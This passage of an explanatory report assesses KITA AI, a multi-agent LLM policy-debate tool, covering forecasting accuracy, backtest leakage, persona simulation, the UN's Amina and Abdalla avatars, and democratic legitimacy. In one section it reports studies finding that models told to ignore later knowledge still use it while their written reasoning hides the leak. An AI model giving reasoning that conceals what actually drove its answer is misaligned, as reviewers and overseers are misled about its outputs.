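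*Exploring the interplay between Planetary Boundaries and Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) shows how much this kind of confusion can matter. The study used a language model to label links between the SDGs and planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits to the environmental damage the Earth can safely absorb. The model labelled 44.9% of the links as trade-offs and 33.8% as synergies. A validation step then separated true trade-offs from "double negatives", apparently cases where both sides get worse together. Only 50.2% of the supposed trade-offs between climate action and the limit on land use were true ones. KITA AI's users therefore have good reason to look at the sentence behind each reported trade-off as well as the count.

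### How well language models predict a policy's effects

Scoring a proposal involves an implicit forecast, since a plan can only help Goal 1 if it would reduce poverty. Recent models are fairly good at explicit forecasts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models researchers' registered study plans and asked them to predict the results. The models could not search the web, and Vivalt used only papers released after each model's knowledge cutoff.

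OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Half of them missed the reported effect by less than 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome varies between people. A simple benchmark, which predicted the average effect in the other papers, had a median error of 0.082. If drivers' monthly incomes had a standard deviation of $100, the model's median error would be $5.30. Its average error, which large misses pull upwards, would be $9.80. That is about the $10 a month that the driver in the original fuel plan would lose, so the forecast might be too rough to show whether the transfer is big enough.

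The models' uncertainty estimates were also good. Vivalt asked for a range with an 80% chance of containing the reported result. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 74.7% to 82.9% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

The models made these forecasts under more favourable conditions than most KITA AI users would have. They received detailed study plans, and their forecasts tended to be better when the descriptions were longer, but a KITA AI user may enter only a paragraph. Almost all the studies were randomised trials, and few found harmful effects. By contrast, ending a fuel subsidy changes prices for the whole country at once, and a minister most needs to know about the people who would lose from it.

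Forecasts based on simulated people have done worse. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small, older language models to imitate 59,508 participants in a climate psychology experiment in 62 countries. The experiment tested 11 interventions meant to change people's beliefs, behaviour and support for climate policy. The simulated answers were almost as close to the real ones as predictions from simple statistical models trained on real data. But the language models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the statistical models.

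Making the simulated people more realistic could even increase some errors. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of real answers from similar participants, individual answers became more accurate, but errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine cases. The largest errors concerned behaviour. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action among real participants, compared with 0.39 among one model's simulated participants. A KITA AI agent that speaks convincingly as a driver may therefore predict poorly whether drivers would raise their fares or take another job.

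In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 economics experiments. The models were 78% accurate overall, but less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known literature that the models may have been trained on, so they could be less accurate on a new policy.

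The results from Vivalt and from Li and Ji differ partly because the models they used differ in strength, so the difference can't be attributed to method alone. The results still give KITA AI's developers a reason to try direct forecasts. A Simulator plugin could turn the winning proposal into a detailed plan that specifies amounts, dates and groups, then have a strong model estimate the plan's effect on each group's income, with a range.

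The range would matter for the verdict. If the forecast for drivers under an immediate end to the subsidy were a 3% loss, with a likely range from an 8% loss to a 2% gain, they might still do better than with the slower plan's 1% gain. A report that gave only the 3% loss would omit both that possibility and the risk of an 8% loss.

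## Testing the tool on past decisions

KITA AI's developers describe two tests that use past policy debates, whose outcomes are already known. In a backtest, the tool runs its own debate on the same question as a real one, with web searches limited to dates before the real debate ended, to see whether it reaches the same outcome. A perturbation test changes the starting facts of a past case and checks whether the council's proposals change to match.

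Suppose a government replaced its fuel subsidy with cash transfers in 2019. In the backtest, the council would succeed if it backed that plan. For the perturbation test, the developers might change the scenario so that every taxi driver is on the welfare register. The objection that drivers would not receive the transfer should then disappear.

United Nations University advertises "validation features against historical scenarios" on its project page, but neither that page nor the developers' paper reports results from such tests. Research on other systems is the best guide to what they could show.

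### How a model can already know the answer

Data leakage means that the answer to a test is in a model's training data or search results. A date filter on searches doesn't remove answers from the training data. If a model was trained on news up to 2026, that data probably includes the outcome of a 2019 reform, and the model's agents can use it without a search.

Telling a model to ignore everything it learned about later years is only a partial remedy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 forecasting questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a model gives an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models did much better on events from before their training ended than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48%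 of that gap. It closed 91% on business questions but just 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because their training data contains so much about elections and similar events. Policy debates are probably closer to the political questions.

The leak rarely showed in the models' written reasoning. Under the instruction, 98.8% of the explanations from models trained for long reasoning contained no forbidden reference to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. An auditor who looked for anachronisms in a KITA AI transcript could therefore miss a leak. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter check that splits a model's reasoning into single claims, dates each one and counts only the verified claims towards the prediction. Even then, later knowledge could influence which claims the model makes.

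Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. If a forecast made without that memory gives a policy a 60% chance of adoption, and the government did adopt it, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If partly remembered news moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error drops by three-quarters, to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this result in general form in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

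Zhang and Stadie also found a flaw in the usual check for leakage, which compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. They tested five leading models only on questions that were still open at the cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, because a model legitimately has more information about the period close to its cutoff. The same effect may explain part of the gap that Li and colleagues measured. Sounder methods are to compare the model with a second one whose training data cannot include the outcomes, or to check for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious under the usual check. Backtests can therefore still be useful if the developers measure the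 leakage.

Testers could also avoid most of this hindsight by using a model released before the real debate ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) recommends relying on a model's release date, because the stated training cutoff can be a few months too early. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch to an older model if a company still offers it. But the result would apply to the older model, which is probably weaker than the one a ministry would use.

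### Why a date filter on searches leaks too

Date-limited searches can reveal later events because web pages change after publication. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Search rankings can also reveal later events, even when the pages are correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

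El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff. They ran searches for 393 forecasting questions through Google's date filter and collected almost 39,000 pages. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. One leak came from a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and was updated until 2023. Another came from a 2016 article with a box of links to recent news.

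A model then forecast 93 events that it could not have known about from training. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. Clean pages barely helped, so almost all the apparent gain from searching came from leaks. Leaks could also make KITA AI look much more accurate than it is.

The filter also uses the end of the real debate as its cutoff date, by which time newspapers may have been reporting the likely result for weeks. An earlier cutoff, such as the day the government published its plan, would make the test harder and more informative.

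*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a stronger defence. Besides the search engine's date filter, it uses date limits on other data tools, a block on websites that would reveal the answer, and a language model that screens results for leaks. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web saved at the time. That would be safest for KITA AI, though archives may hold little on the countries where local context matters most.

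The choice of cases can give away answers even if the documents don't. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that somebody is already grading the answer in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. If the developers choose only famous reforms, the tool can score well by predicting that every reform went ahead. They should include plans that governments quietly dropped.

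### What score would be impressive

Imagine a backtest with 20 past proposals, of which governments adopted 14. A tool that always answers "adopted" gets 70% right without considering any arguments. KITA AI has to beat that baseline, and with 20 cases it could easily do so by luck. A tool with a 70% chance of being right on each case gets 15 or more right about 42% of the time:

P(15 or more) = the sum, for k from 15 to 20, of C(20, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.42,

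where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 20.

A score of 15 is therefore hardly evidence of skill. A score of 18 or more would be, because a tool without skill would reach it only 3.5% of the time. But a better tool, with an 80% chance of getting each case right, would reach 18 in only 21% of such tests, so twenty cases are too few to distinguish the two reliably.

The developers should also compare the council with a single language model that reads the same documents and predicts the outcome directly. Both would benefit from much the same leakage, so the difference between their scores would better measure what the debate contributes.

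### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) report a test fairly close to a KITA AI backtest. They simulated how 710 members voted on 47 proposals in 2024, 27,770 decisions in all. A persona included the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European political group. The model read speeches from the real debate, without the speakers' names or parties, then voted for or against the proposal or abstained. To limit leakage, the researchers used Llama 3, whose stated training cutoff was before the first vote.

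About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so simple accuracy would have made the model look better than it was. The researchers instead used a weighted F1 score. For each kind of vote, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that vote that were right with the share of real votes of that kind that it correctly predicted. The weighted score averages the F1 scores according to how common each kind of vote was, and a perfect score is 1.

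| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Always predicting "for" | 0.666 |
| Llama 3 8B, name only | 0.681 |
| Llama 3 8B, name and national party | 0.722 |
| Llama 3 8B, all attributes | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 70B, all attributes | 0.793 |

The best set-up clearly beat the baseline, and these models are now old. This set-up also predicted each political group's majority position 86% of the time. But the test is smaller than the number of decisions suggests, because there were only 47 proposals and members of a party mostly vote together.

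Party membership accounted for most of what the persona added, and KITA AI's stakeholders, such as a taxi driver considering a fuel subsidy, have no equivalent. The model also had the real speeches to work from, while a KITA AI council must generate the arguments itself.

Accuracy was lowest for groups on the far left and the right, and the best model almost never predicted an abstention. Those errors matter for a tool meant to preserve minority positions, and a good overall score can hide them because a model can earn it by predicting centrist groups correctly.

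### Changing the facts of a past case

Kreutner and colleagues also had a model rewrite the speeches to argue the opposite side, then repeated the votes. In the set-up they used for this test, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. Personas from centrist groups hardly changed their votes, but those from the far left and the right voted against proposals much more often. The researchers conclude that models have trouble sticking to views far from their default, although differences in style between the real and rewritten speeches may have contributed. In a KITA AI council, an agent with an unusual position might therefore give it up too readily when others argue against it.

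A good council should respond to relevant facts and ignore wording. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, found that committees of AI agents often reach different decisions when only the phrasing or formatting of a scenario changes. Five agents debated 20 versions of each of 12 policy scenarios, for 20 rounds each time. The researchers removed all randomness, so an exact rerun gave an identical debate. Decisions were frequently more stable when the agents gave a single independent judgement, so the debate itself seems to have magnified small differences.

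Committees of AI agents running on commercial services, which KITA AI also uses, were unstable even with identical wording and the randomness setting at zero. Shimao and colleagues cut the number of earlier arguments that agents could remember from 15 to 3, and this reduced the divergence in all four scenarios where they tried it. The result suggests one way to make the Debate Engine steadier.

A perturbation test therefore needs a control. If, in a hypothetical test, putting the drivers on the register changed the council's proposal in 12 of 20 runs, but just rewording the original case changed it in 9 of 20, most of the apparent response could be noise. The developers should also write down before the test which way the proposal ought to move, because nobody knows what the government would have done if the facts had been different.

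Changing the stated date can also expose leakage. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models a set of economic statistics, asked for a forecast, and told them to use no knowledge from after an earlier date. They then moved the stated forecast date far into the future but left the statistics unchanged. A model that followed the instruction should have given the same forecasts, but none of the tested models did. KITA AI's developers could present the 2019 fuel debate as one from 2035. If the council backed the real plan only under the true date, its decision would probably reflect knowledge of the outcome. The date can matter for legitimate reasons, though, because an agent may expect a different number of electric taxis in 2035.

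### Why the real outcome may be the wrong target

Even a backtest that matches the past decision cannot show that a council represented people well, because past outcomes depended on who had power. In the 2019 case, the finance ministry may have wanted the money, the taxi drivers may have won a concession by blocking roads, and the unregistered households may have received nothing because nobody asked them. A council without an agent for those households could reproduce this outcome perfectly. If the council included one, it might call for a registration drive before the subsidy ended, and the developers would have to count that as a failure. If they adjusted the Agent Builder to improve its backtest scores, they could remove agents for the groups that the tool is meant to include.

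A minister may still want to know which plan would get through parliament, and backtesting suits that purpose. But such a forecast must account for power, including who can call a strike or bring down a coalition. KITA AI's developers don't describe a way to represent power in its personas.

The tool is also hard to score against a single real outcome because it can report several defensible plans. The developers could count a success whenever the real outcome is among those plans, but this would reward long lists. If there are four possible outcomes and the report lists three at random, it includes the real one 75% of the time. Dividing the credit by the number of plans would fix this, because three random plans would then earn 0.75 ÷ 3 = 0.25 on average, the same as one. The score would still not measure whether the council understood why people disagreed.

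### Experts as a yardstick

Researchers at the UNU institute in Macau have compared language models with local experts instead. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 scenarios about homelessness in Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau, each with four policies to choose from. The team, which includes KITA AI's Georgina Curto, wrote the first scenario with experts, and the language model GPT-4.1 generated the others for people to review. Two experts from each city except Macau then ranked the policies in ten local scenarios.

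| City | GPT-4.1 and an expert chose the same policy | The two experts chose the same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% |

The first column averages the results for the two experts. Random choice would give 25%.

The second column, which comes from a January 2026 revision, shows that the experts agreed with each other no more often than the model agreed with them. The model's 50% agreement is therefore less poor than it seems. But the sample is small, and a model choosing at random would match one expert on five or more of ten scenarios about 8% of the time.

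Le Coz and colleagues learned more from the kind of policy each side preferred. Experts often chose training, participation or ties to the community, while GPT-4.1 leaned towards immediate physical safety. For people living in vehicles in South Bend, an expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms, and GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park. Personas running on one model might share such a preference, and a single agreement rate would not show it.

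The team also tested some of the policies in a computer simulation of homelessness in Barcelona, where GPT-4.1's choices met people's needs slightly better than the expert's. This is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 chose better policies, because another language model translated the policies into changes in the simulation.

Written scenarios may also be easier than real cases. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models use real data to rank people seeking homelessness services by priority for help. The rankings were inconsistent, and their correlation with official scoring systems was negligible or negative.

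### Tests that would suit KITA AI better

The developers could compare a council's arguments with the record of a public consultation, which shows what many people argued, including those who lost. *DOCKET* (2026) made this kind of comparison for US federal rulemaking, in which agencies must invite public comments and answer the significant ones. About 60% of the claims in comments written by language models concerned procedure, compared with 16% in people's comments. Claims from personal experience almost disappeared from the models' comments, at 0.8%. The models did not debate each other as a council does, but the result suggests that a KITA AI debate could also lack such claims. An agent for the unregistered household might cite the eligibility rules but not mention the two bus rides to the welfare office.

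Another comparison used a real deliberation about nuclear power in South Korea in 2017. According to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents built from the participants did not change their opinions in the same way the participants had. Much of the change in the agents' opinions also occurred without any discussion. The agents did produce varied arguments on both sides, and more of them as the debate went on. These results support using a council to collect arguments more than to predict where a debate will lead, though the arguments need checking too.

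A comparison with a future consultation would avoid leakage. A ministry could run KITA AI before the consultation opened, seal the transcript and compare it with the public's responses when the consultation closed, perhaps within months. Suppose the public raised 40 distinct objections and the council had found 24 of them, or 60%. The ministry should break that figure down by group, because the council might have found 18 of the 20 objections from business and only 6 of the 20 from poor households. It should also count the objections that only the council raised. Some would be false alarms, but others could be concerns of people who never heard about the consultation.

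Somebody has to ask those people directly. Members of any affected group could review their agent's statements, as native speakers might for a minority language. In this case, the agent's statements would be mixed with real members' statements, all unlabelled. Leaving the review to a language model would be risky. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), people were about 87% accurate on a task about how others perceive personas, while the best of seven models was 61.7% accurate. The largest gaps were in credibility and empathy. Carers and specialists can help when members need support to take part, and *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) argues that they can spot subtle misrepresentations.

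Such raters could also judge whether the council had the right amount of conflict. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) tested whether seven models placed men's and women's opinions as far apart as the people relying on the simulation would expect. The expected difference was large on abortion and insignificant on gold. Four models exaggerated the difference on gold, and the other three showed no significant difference on abortion, so none met both expectations. Because expectations can be wrong, a ministry would need to find out from real drivers and farmers how far apart their opinions are before using this test on the fuel debate.

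## Whether a simulated debate can make policy more inclusive

Whether KITA AI makes policy more inclusive depends on how officials use its simulated debates. They could treat a debate as support for their own thinking, as consultation, as representation, or as the decision itself. Officials could use a debate to anticipate every objection to the fuel plan and still give the unregistered household no more say than before.

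| Activity | What it involves in the fuel case | What the unregistered household gains |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation support | Officials read arguments before they make up their minds | Perhaps a better-informed official |
| Consultation | The ministry asks households about the plan and considers their answers | A chance to speak |
| Representation | Somebody whom the households chose, or can dismiss, speaks for them | A spokesperson who answers to them |
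| Decision | The cabinet or parliament adopts a plan | An outcome, and officials to hold responsible for it |

United Nations University and its partners claim only to support deliberation. They write that KITA AI's outcomes "should not be regarded as consultations with the population" and that domain experts must interpret the agents' reasons, because a debate carries the biases of the underlying models whatever the personas' instructions. That is true, but removing the biases would not turn a debate into a consultation, because nobody from the population would have been asked for their views.

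On the project page, United Nations University makes a more ambitious promise, that the tool ensures vulnerable voices are "mapped, evaluated, and respected". The argument graph can map an objection and the Report Engine can evaluate it. But respect depends on whether officials listen to the people concerned and give their interests weight, and the same page leaves the decision to those officials. "For All" fairly describes the tool's aim, but "With All" implies that the people affected take part, which the default process does not require.

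The developers consulted people about the design, and they mention needs expressed by UN stakeholders and Indonesian policymakers, but not by the communities that the agents would portray. They also suggest that the Contextualizer could look at selected online forums for a fuller picture of public opinion. Real people write those posts, but not in reply to the ministry, and families without internet access can't contribute.

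### The case for digital representation

Eduardo Albrecht, an anthropologist and senior fellow at the university's Centre for Policy Research in New York, has made the fullest case for simulated stakeholders at the UN. In *AI Agents in Global Governance* (2025), he describes a "perspective deficit" in international decisions, which seldom reflect the views of people in conflict zones, the very young or the very old. He suggests that AI agents could help assess needs quickly, let negotiators practise against realistic opponents, and test a policy in a dialogue between simulated groups before officials approach the real ones.

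He also quotes researchers at the Macau institute, where KITA AI was later based, who suggested using AI proxies to speak for future generations or any marginalised group. Proxies are easier to defend for future generations, who cannot speak for themselves, than for living people such as taxi drivers and smallholders.

Applied to policy, the argument has four premises:

1. Officials seldom hear from some of the groups that a policy affects.
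2. Consulting those groups is often slow, dangerous or impossible.
3. A simulation can raise their concerns.
4. Officials who know about those concerns make better decisions.

If all four hold, simulating the missing groups should improve policy. Albrecht's argument also depends on a comparison with existing methods, which have faults of their own. Aid workers often depend on untrained interpreters. People may adjust their answers when the interviewer seems to control the food supply, and the people who join a focus group may not be the ones who most need help. During the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, ordinary interviews were slow and dangerous. KITA AI, by contrast, takes only several minutes to run a new debate and both of its tests on past cases.

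Albrecht does not want agents to replace people. He argues that participation is a right and builds trust in institutions, so communities that see AI proxies taking their place may lose that trust. He wants communities to be able to opt out of being simulated.

### Amina and Abdalla

*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes an experiment with this idea, the closest precedent for KITA AI at the university. The experiment has two talking video avatars. Amina portrays a middle-aged refugee in Chad's Metche camp, where most residents are Masalit who fled the war in Darfur. Abdalla portrays a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that many of those refugees fled. Aid workers would ask Amina about life in the camp, and negotiators would practise negotiating with Abdalla.

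The project grew out of a class on AI for conflict prevention that Albrecht taught, according to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025). It worked in three steps:

1. An AI system that Albrecht calls an "anthropologist agent" built a separate library for each avatar. It collected several dozen surveys, reports and articles, and a similar number of cultural sources, such as folklore, religious texts, local news and diaspora forums.
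2. When a user asked a question, the software retrieved the most relevant passages from the library.
3. An OpenAI language model used the passages to write a reply, which the avatar spoke.

The researchers tested Amina with 20 questions based on four published surveys and reports about refugees in Chad. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees. Amina got 16 right, or 80%. Albrecht describes the test as preliminary and warns that the avatar might answer differently if asked again.

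The transcript makes the score look weaker. Amina got eight of the twelve yes-or-no questions right, while a program that always answered "yes" would have got ten. The two questions with "no" as the majority answer were both about education, and Amina got both wrong, portraying a family with more schooling than most. In one survey, 77% of the women had received no education, but Amina answered that she had been to school. In another, 54% of households reported that their children had not attended school in Sudan in 2023, but Amina answered that hers had.

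The other two errors were more reasonable. Amina reported having no diagnosis of anaemia and no measles vaccination records, which could be true of a real refugee. Amina's answers to the remaining eight questions all counted as correct, but the marking was generous. For example, when asked which of four dangers the family had met on its journey, Amina named three, including the most common one.

The surveys were also an imperfect basis for comparison. Two date from 2021, but Amina's family flees in June 2023, according to her story as quoted in 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*. The researchers kept all four sources out of Amina's library, but the working paper acknowledges that the language model could have seen them in training. A later blog post, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025), states that the questions were not in Amina's training data, which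 the evidence does not establish.

For Abdalla, the researchers relied on their own reading of a practice negotiation about aid convoys to the besieged city of El Fasher. Abdalla insisted on military escorts, but in the next reply welcomed a monitoring body with community representatives and no soldiers. Albrecht read this as a calculated mix of resistance and cooperation typical of armed groups. The paper does not compare the replies with those of a real commander. A negotiator who practised on an accommodating avatar could be badly prepared for a hostile commander.

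The researchers also had the two avatars discuss what would improve life in the region. Abdalla supported more food aid, better healthcare, education and safe spaces for women. Albrecht found these points of agreement surprising and thought they might be a sign of common ground. A simpler explanation is that language models tend to agree with each other, and the researchers prompted each avatar by asking what it thought of the other's last statement.

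### Reactions from aid workers and the press

The centre presented the avatars at a workshop in May 2025, where speakers included staff from the UN Development Programme, UN peace operations and Meta. The organisers stated in United Nations University's *AI agents in humanitarian action* that taking part did not mean endorsing the technology.

Some participants objected to the whole idea. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees could tell their own stories. Others feared that the avatars would reinforce biases, or "sanitize or downplay real human suffering", as Albrecht reported afterwards. Participants saw some promise in using personas to help aid workers examine their own assumptions before meeting a community. That use depends less on the persona, because the aid workers still meet the community.

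The press took up the story in July. 404 Media pointed out that the UN itself considers the dehumanisation of refugees a major problem, and that the project was trying to help by using an "inhuman technology". According to People of Color in Tech, 404 Media's reporter Matthew Gault found the replies "generic and stilted", as if the avatars had learned from UN reports and not from interviews with refugees. Amina's library did consist of published material, so the criticism was largely accurate.

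Albrecht replied that he and his students were "just playing around with the concept" and not proposing a solution for the UN (Ha, 2025, *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar*). Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led the centre's work on AI policy, said the aim was to give the UN access to independent academic research.

That reply understates how far the working paper went. The paper recommends a gradual, pilot-based approach if organisations adopt personas at all, but it also suggests that Amina's answers could help make a quick case to donors about whom to prioritise. Albrecht calls personas an enhancement to surveys and not a replacement, but elsewhere writes that they can be used instead of older methods in high-risk situations, so a tool meant to support surveys could end up replacing them.

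He had accepted much of the criticism before the press coverage. In the June blog post, he warned that personas could create an "illusion of community engagement". His main remedy, already in the working paper, was to give communities real power over their portrayal, for example by letting refugee-led organisations from Darfur approve or change Amina. The paper does not report that any of these organisations approved or changed the avatar before it went online.

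### People who could speak for themselves

Officials may seldom hear from a group because they have made it hard for its members to speak, and a simulation does not remove those obstacles. If the ministry holds its hearing on the fuel plan in the capital, on a working day and in the official language, few unregistered families will attend. An evening session near an informal settlement, with an interpreter and bus fares paid, would bring in more of them.

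Consultation is also possible more often than one might expect, even where it is difficult. In the autumn of 2024, during the war, the UN refugee agency interviewed newly arrived households at two border crossings, and those interviews produced one of the surveys used to test Amina. The argument for a simulation is strongest in active combat zones and fast-moving epidemics, where consultation is harder. But a persona's answers are also hard to check there, and Amina's test does not show how accurate they would be. The case for skipping interviews is much weaker for a fuel reform, because a ministry normally plans one months ahead.

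A finance ministry that can get a list of household concerns cheaply and in minutes may see less reason to pay for fieldwork. This risk is predicted and has not been documented for KITA AI, but Albrecht notes that the UN's persistent funding shortfalls make cheap methods attractive.

Even an accurate persona might not tell officials anything new. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that a shortage of ideas holds democratic politics back. They think a sufficiently open debate will produce a wide enough range of proposals, and that compromise depends more on the participants' strategic interests. Their argument counts against using KITA AI where unions, parties and charities already argue in public. It is weaker for the unregistered household, because a debate that leaves it out is not fully open.

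### What a proxy cannot provide

Lazar and Manuali reviewed projects that use language models to summarise public views, combine opinions, stand in for voters or run discussions, and judged these projects against six democratic values. The last column below shows how those values apply to a KITA AI debate held without a public hearing.

| Value | What it means | What the simulated debate could contribute |
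|---|---|---|
| Equality | Every citizen has an equal right to contribute | Nothing directly, because the user or a model chooses the council |
| Authorisation | Citizens control those who use power on their behalf | A published transcript, which critics could use to hold officials to account |
| Participation | People develop civic virtue by taking part | Nothing for the groups that the agents portray |
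| Conciliation | Opponents find compromises, and losers have reason to accept the result | Possible compromises, but little reason for losers to accept them |
| Transformation | People change their views by engaging with each other | A change of mind among officials, but not between drivers and households |
| Collective intelligence | Decisions draw on knowledge spread across many people | Arguments from written sources, but not what people have never written down |

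The projects closest to KITA AI train a model to predict a particular voter's preferences and use it as that person's proxy. Lazar and Manuali accept that such a proxy might one day follow a voter's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they object that even an accurate proxy treats those preferences as fixed. A driver who met an unregistered family at a hearing might come to support paying for a registration drive. A proxy trained on the driver's earlier answers would miss that change, and if it took the driver's place at the hearing, the driver would never meet the family.

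Some of this criticism does not apply to KITA AI, whose agents neither vote nor bind anyone. But a voter's proxy represents a real voter who can object to what it does, whereas KITA AI's taxi driver is a composite, so no particular driver has the standing to correct it. If the simulated driver accepts a bad offer, the model company, the developers and the ministry have all shaped that answer, and real drivers cannot dismiss any of them for it. Fournier-Tombs raised a broader version of this worry in a 2024 article for Carnegie Council, warning that people could lose their agency in shaping society if deliberation took place only between digital twins.

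At a 2026 Carnegie Council panel, Albrecht answered that citizens need an institution that lets them see how AI represents them and correct it by saying, "That's not my thought." By then he headed Dublr, a company that creates simulated samples of citizens for governments, so he had a commercial interest in the idea.

Alexis Crews, a fellow panellist, was "not quite sold". She asked how such a system would represent speakers of languages that the models do not cover, and whether citizens wanted governments to use their data this way. Albrecht replied that AI translation can bring minority-language speakers into a discussion, and that governments already hold the data. The first reply is a good argument for using AI translation at real hearings, but it does not show that a model can speak for people who are absent.

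An institution of this kind would be easier to build where each agent represents a real person. *Habermolt*, a public platform described by The Living Library, has AI agents deliberate on behalf of actual users, who can at least know that an agent is speaking for them. The unregistered household would be much harder to include, because the state does not have its address and cannot tell the family that a persona exists. A food bank that knows such families could review the persona with them, provided that the ministry were required to act on the corrections.

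Without that power, a review could become another way to collect information. Musaab Abdalhadi, who works for Save the Children in Sudan, said in a Humanitarian Leadership Academy (2026) discussion that communities in crisis increasingly supply data to humanitarian AI systems but do not decide how those systems work.

### Whether experts would catch a mistake

KITA AI's main safeguard is human review, but its developers have not published a test of whether experts correct the errors in its debates. Even when a minister makes the final decision, the minister can approve a report without noticing what is wrong with it.

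Amina's errors are hard to spot without the survey. The avatar's answer about valuing girls' education sounds plausible unless the reader knows that most of the women had no schooling. Reviewers can best correct a persona where good information already exists, but that is where officials need the persona least. Where a simulation would be most useful, reviewers may have no more information than the model.

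Evidence from related systems also raises doubts. The forecasting tests showed that a model's written reasons can hide a leak, and the homelessness study showed that local experts often disagree about the best policy. A ministry could therefore receive very different corrections depending on which expert it hired.

Review can also become a formality. Fournier-Tombs, now New York State's chief AI officer, told the Carnegie Council audience that putting human oversight into practice mostly means checklists, questionnaires and proof that agencies have checked their models. Such records help an auditor but do not show whether the reviewer changed anything. At the same event, a lecturer described students who insisted that an AI-written essay expressed what they had already thought. This is an anecdote, but officials who read a fluent argument before forming their own could react the same way.

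The ministry could reduce that risk by asking experts to list their objections to the fuel plan before they see the debate. The developers could also measure how well review works by planting errors in transcripts. Suppose that a transcript contains 100 claims, of which 10 are false, and that an expert removes six of the false claims and nine true ones. Four of the remaining 85 claims would be false, so the error rate would fall from 10% to 4.7%. But if most of the nine true claims came from the unregistered household's agent, the review would have made the transcript more accurate and less inclusive. A test should therefore count both kinds of mistake, group by group. (These numbers are invented.)

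### Three uses of the fuel debate

Suppose the ministry runs the fuel debate a month before a public hearing. The unregistered household's agent generates the objection that the family would pay higher fares and receive no transfer. Officials use this to plan the hearing, not as testimony. They invite a food bank, add an evening session near an informal settlement, and prepare questions about which documents people lack and how far they live from the welfare office.

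The arguments support this use. The simulation only has to suggest a useful question, and the people at the hearing can correct whatever it got wrong. If the agent's concern is irrelevant, the ministry has only wasted a question. Officials should still begin by asking people what worries them about the plan, so that the simulation does not determine what gets discussed. A drivers' association or a food bank could also use KITA AI to prepare its evidence and anticipate the ministry's replies. Lazar and Manuali favour using language models this way, outside formal decision-making, to help citizens find information and hold leaders to account.

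Albrecht's comparison with having no data supports replacing the ministry's hearing with the debate only when nobody can safely or quickly reach the people affected. Even then, the debate should be a clearly labelled stopgap until somebody can. The fuel case does not qualify, because a ministry that fears an early announcement would cause a rush on petrol can still ask about the design of the transfers without revealing the date. A simulation may also be worse than nothing. A ministry that knows it has no information about unregistered families might set aside a hardship fund, but with a convincing transcript it might think it already understands them.

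Finally, suppose that the cabinet has already decided to end the subsidy at once, and the ministry then runs KITA AI and announces that a council including poor households has examined the plan. None of the arguments for simulation supports this use. The debate came too late to inform the decision, and the ministry is claiming the authority of poor households it never consulted. If the cabinet will not reopen its decision, the ministry could still use the debate to look for kinds of families that the transfers will miss, and then send somebody to find them.
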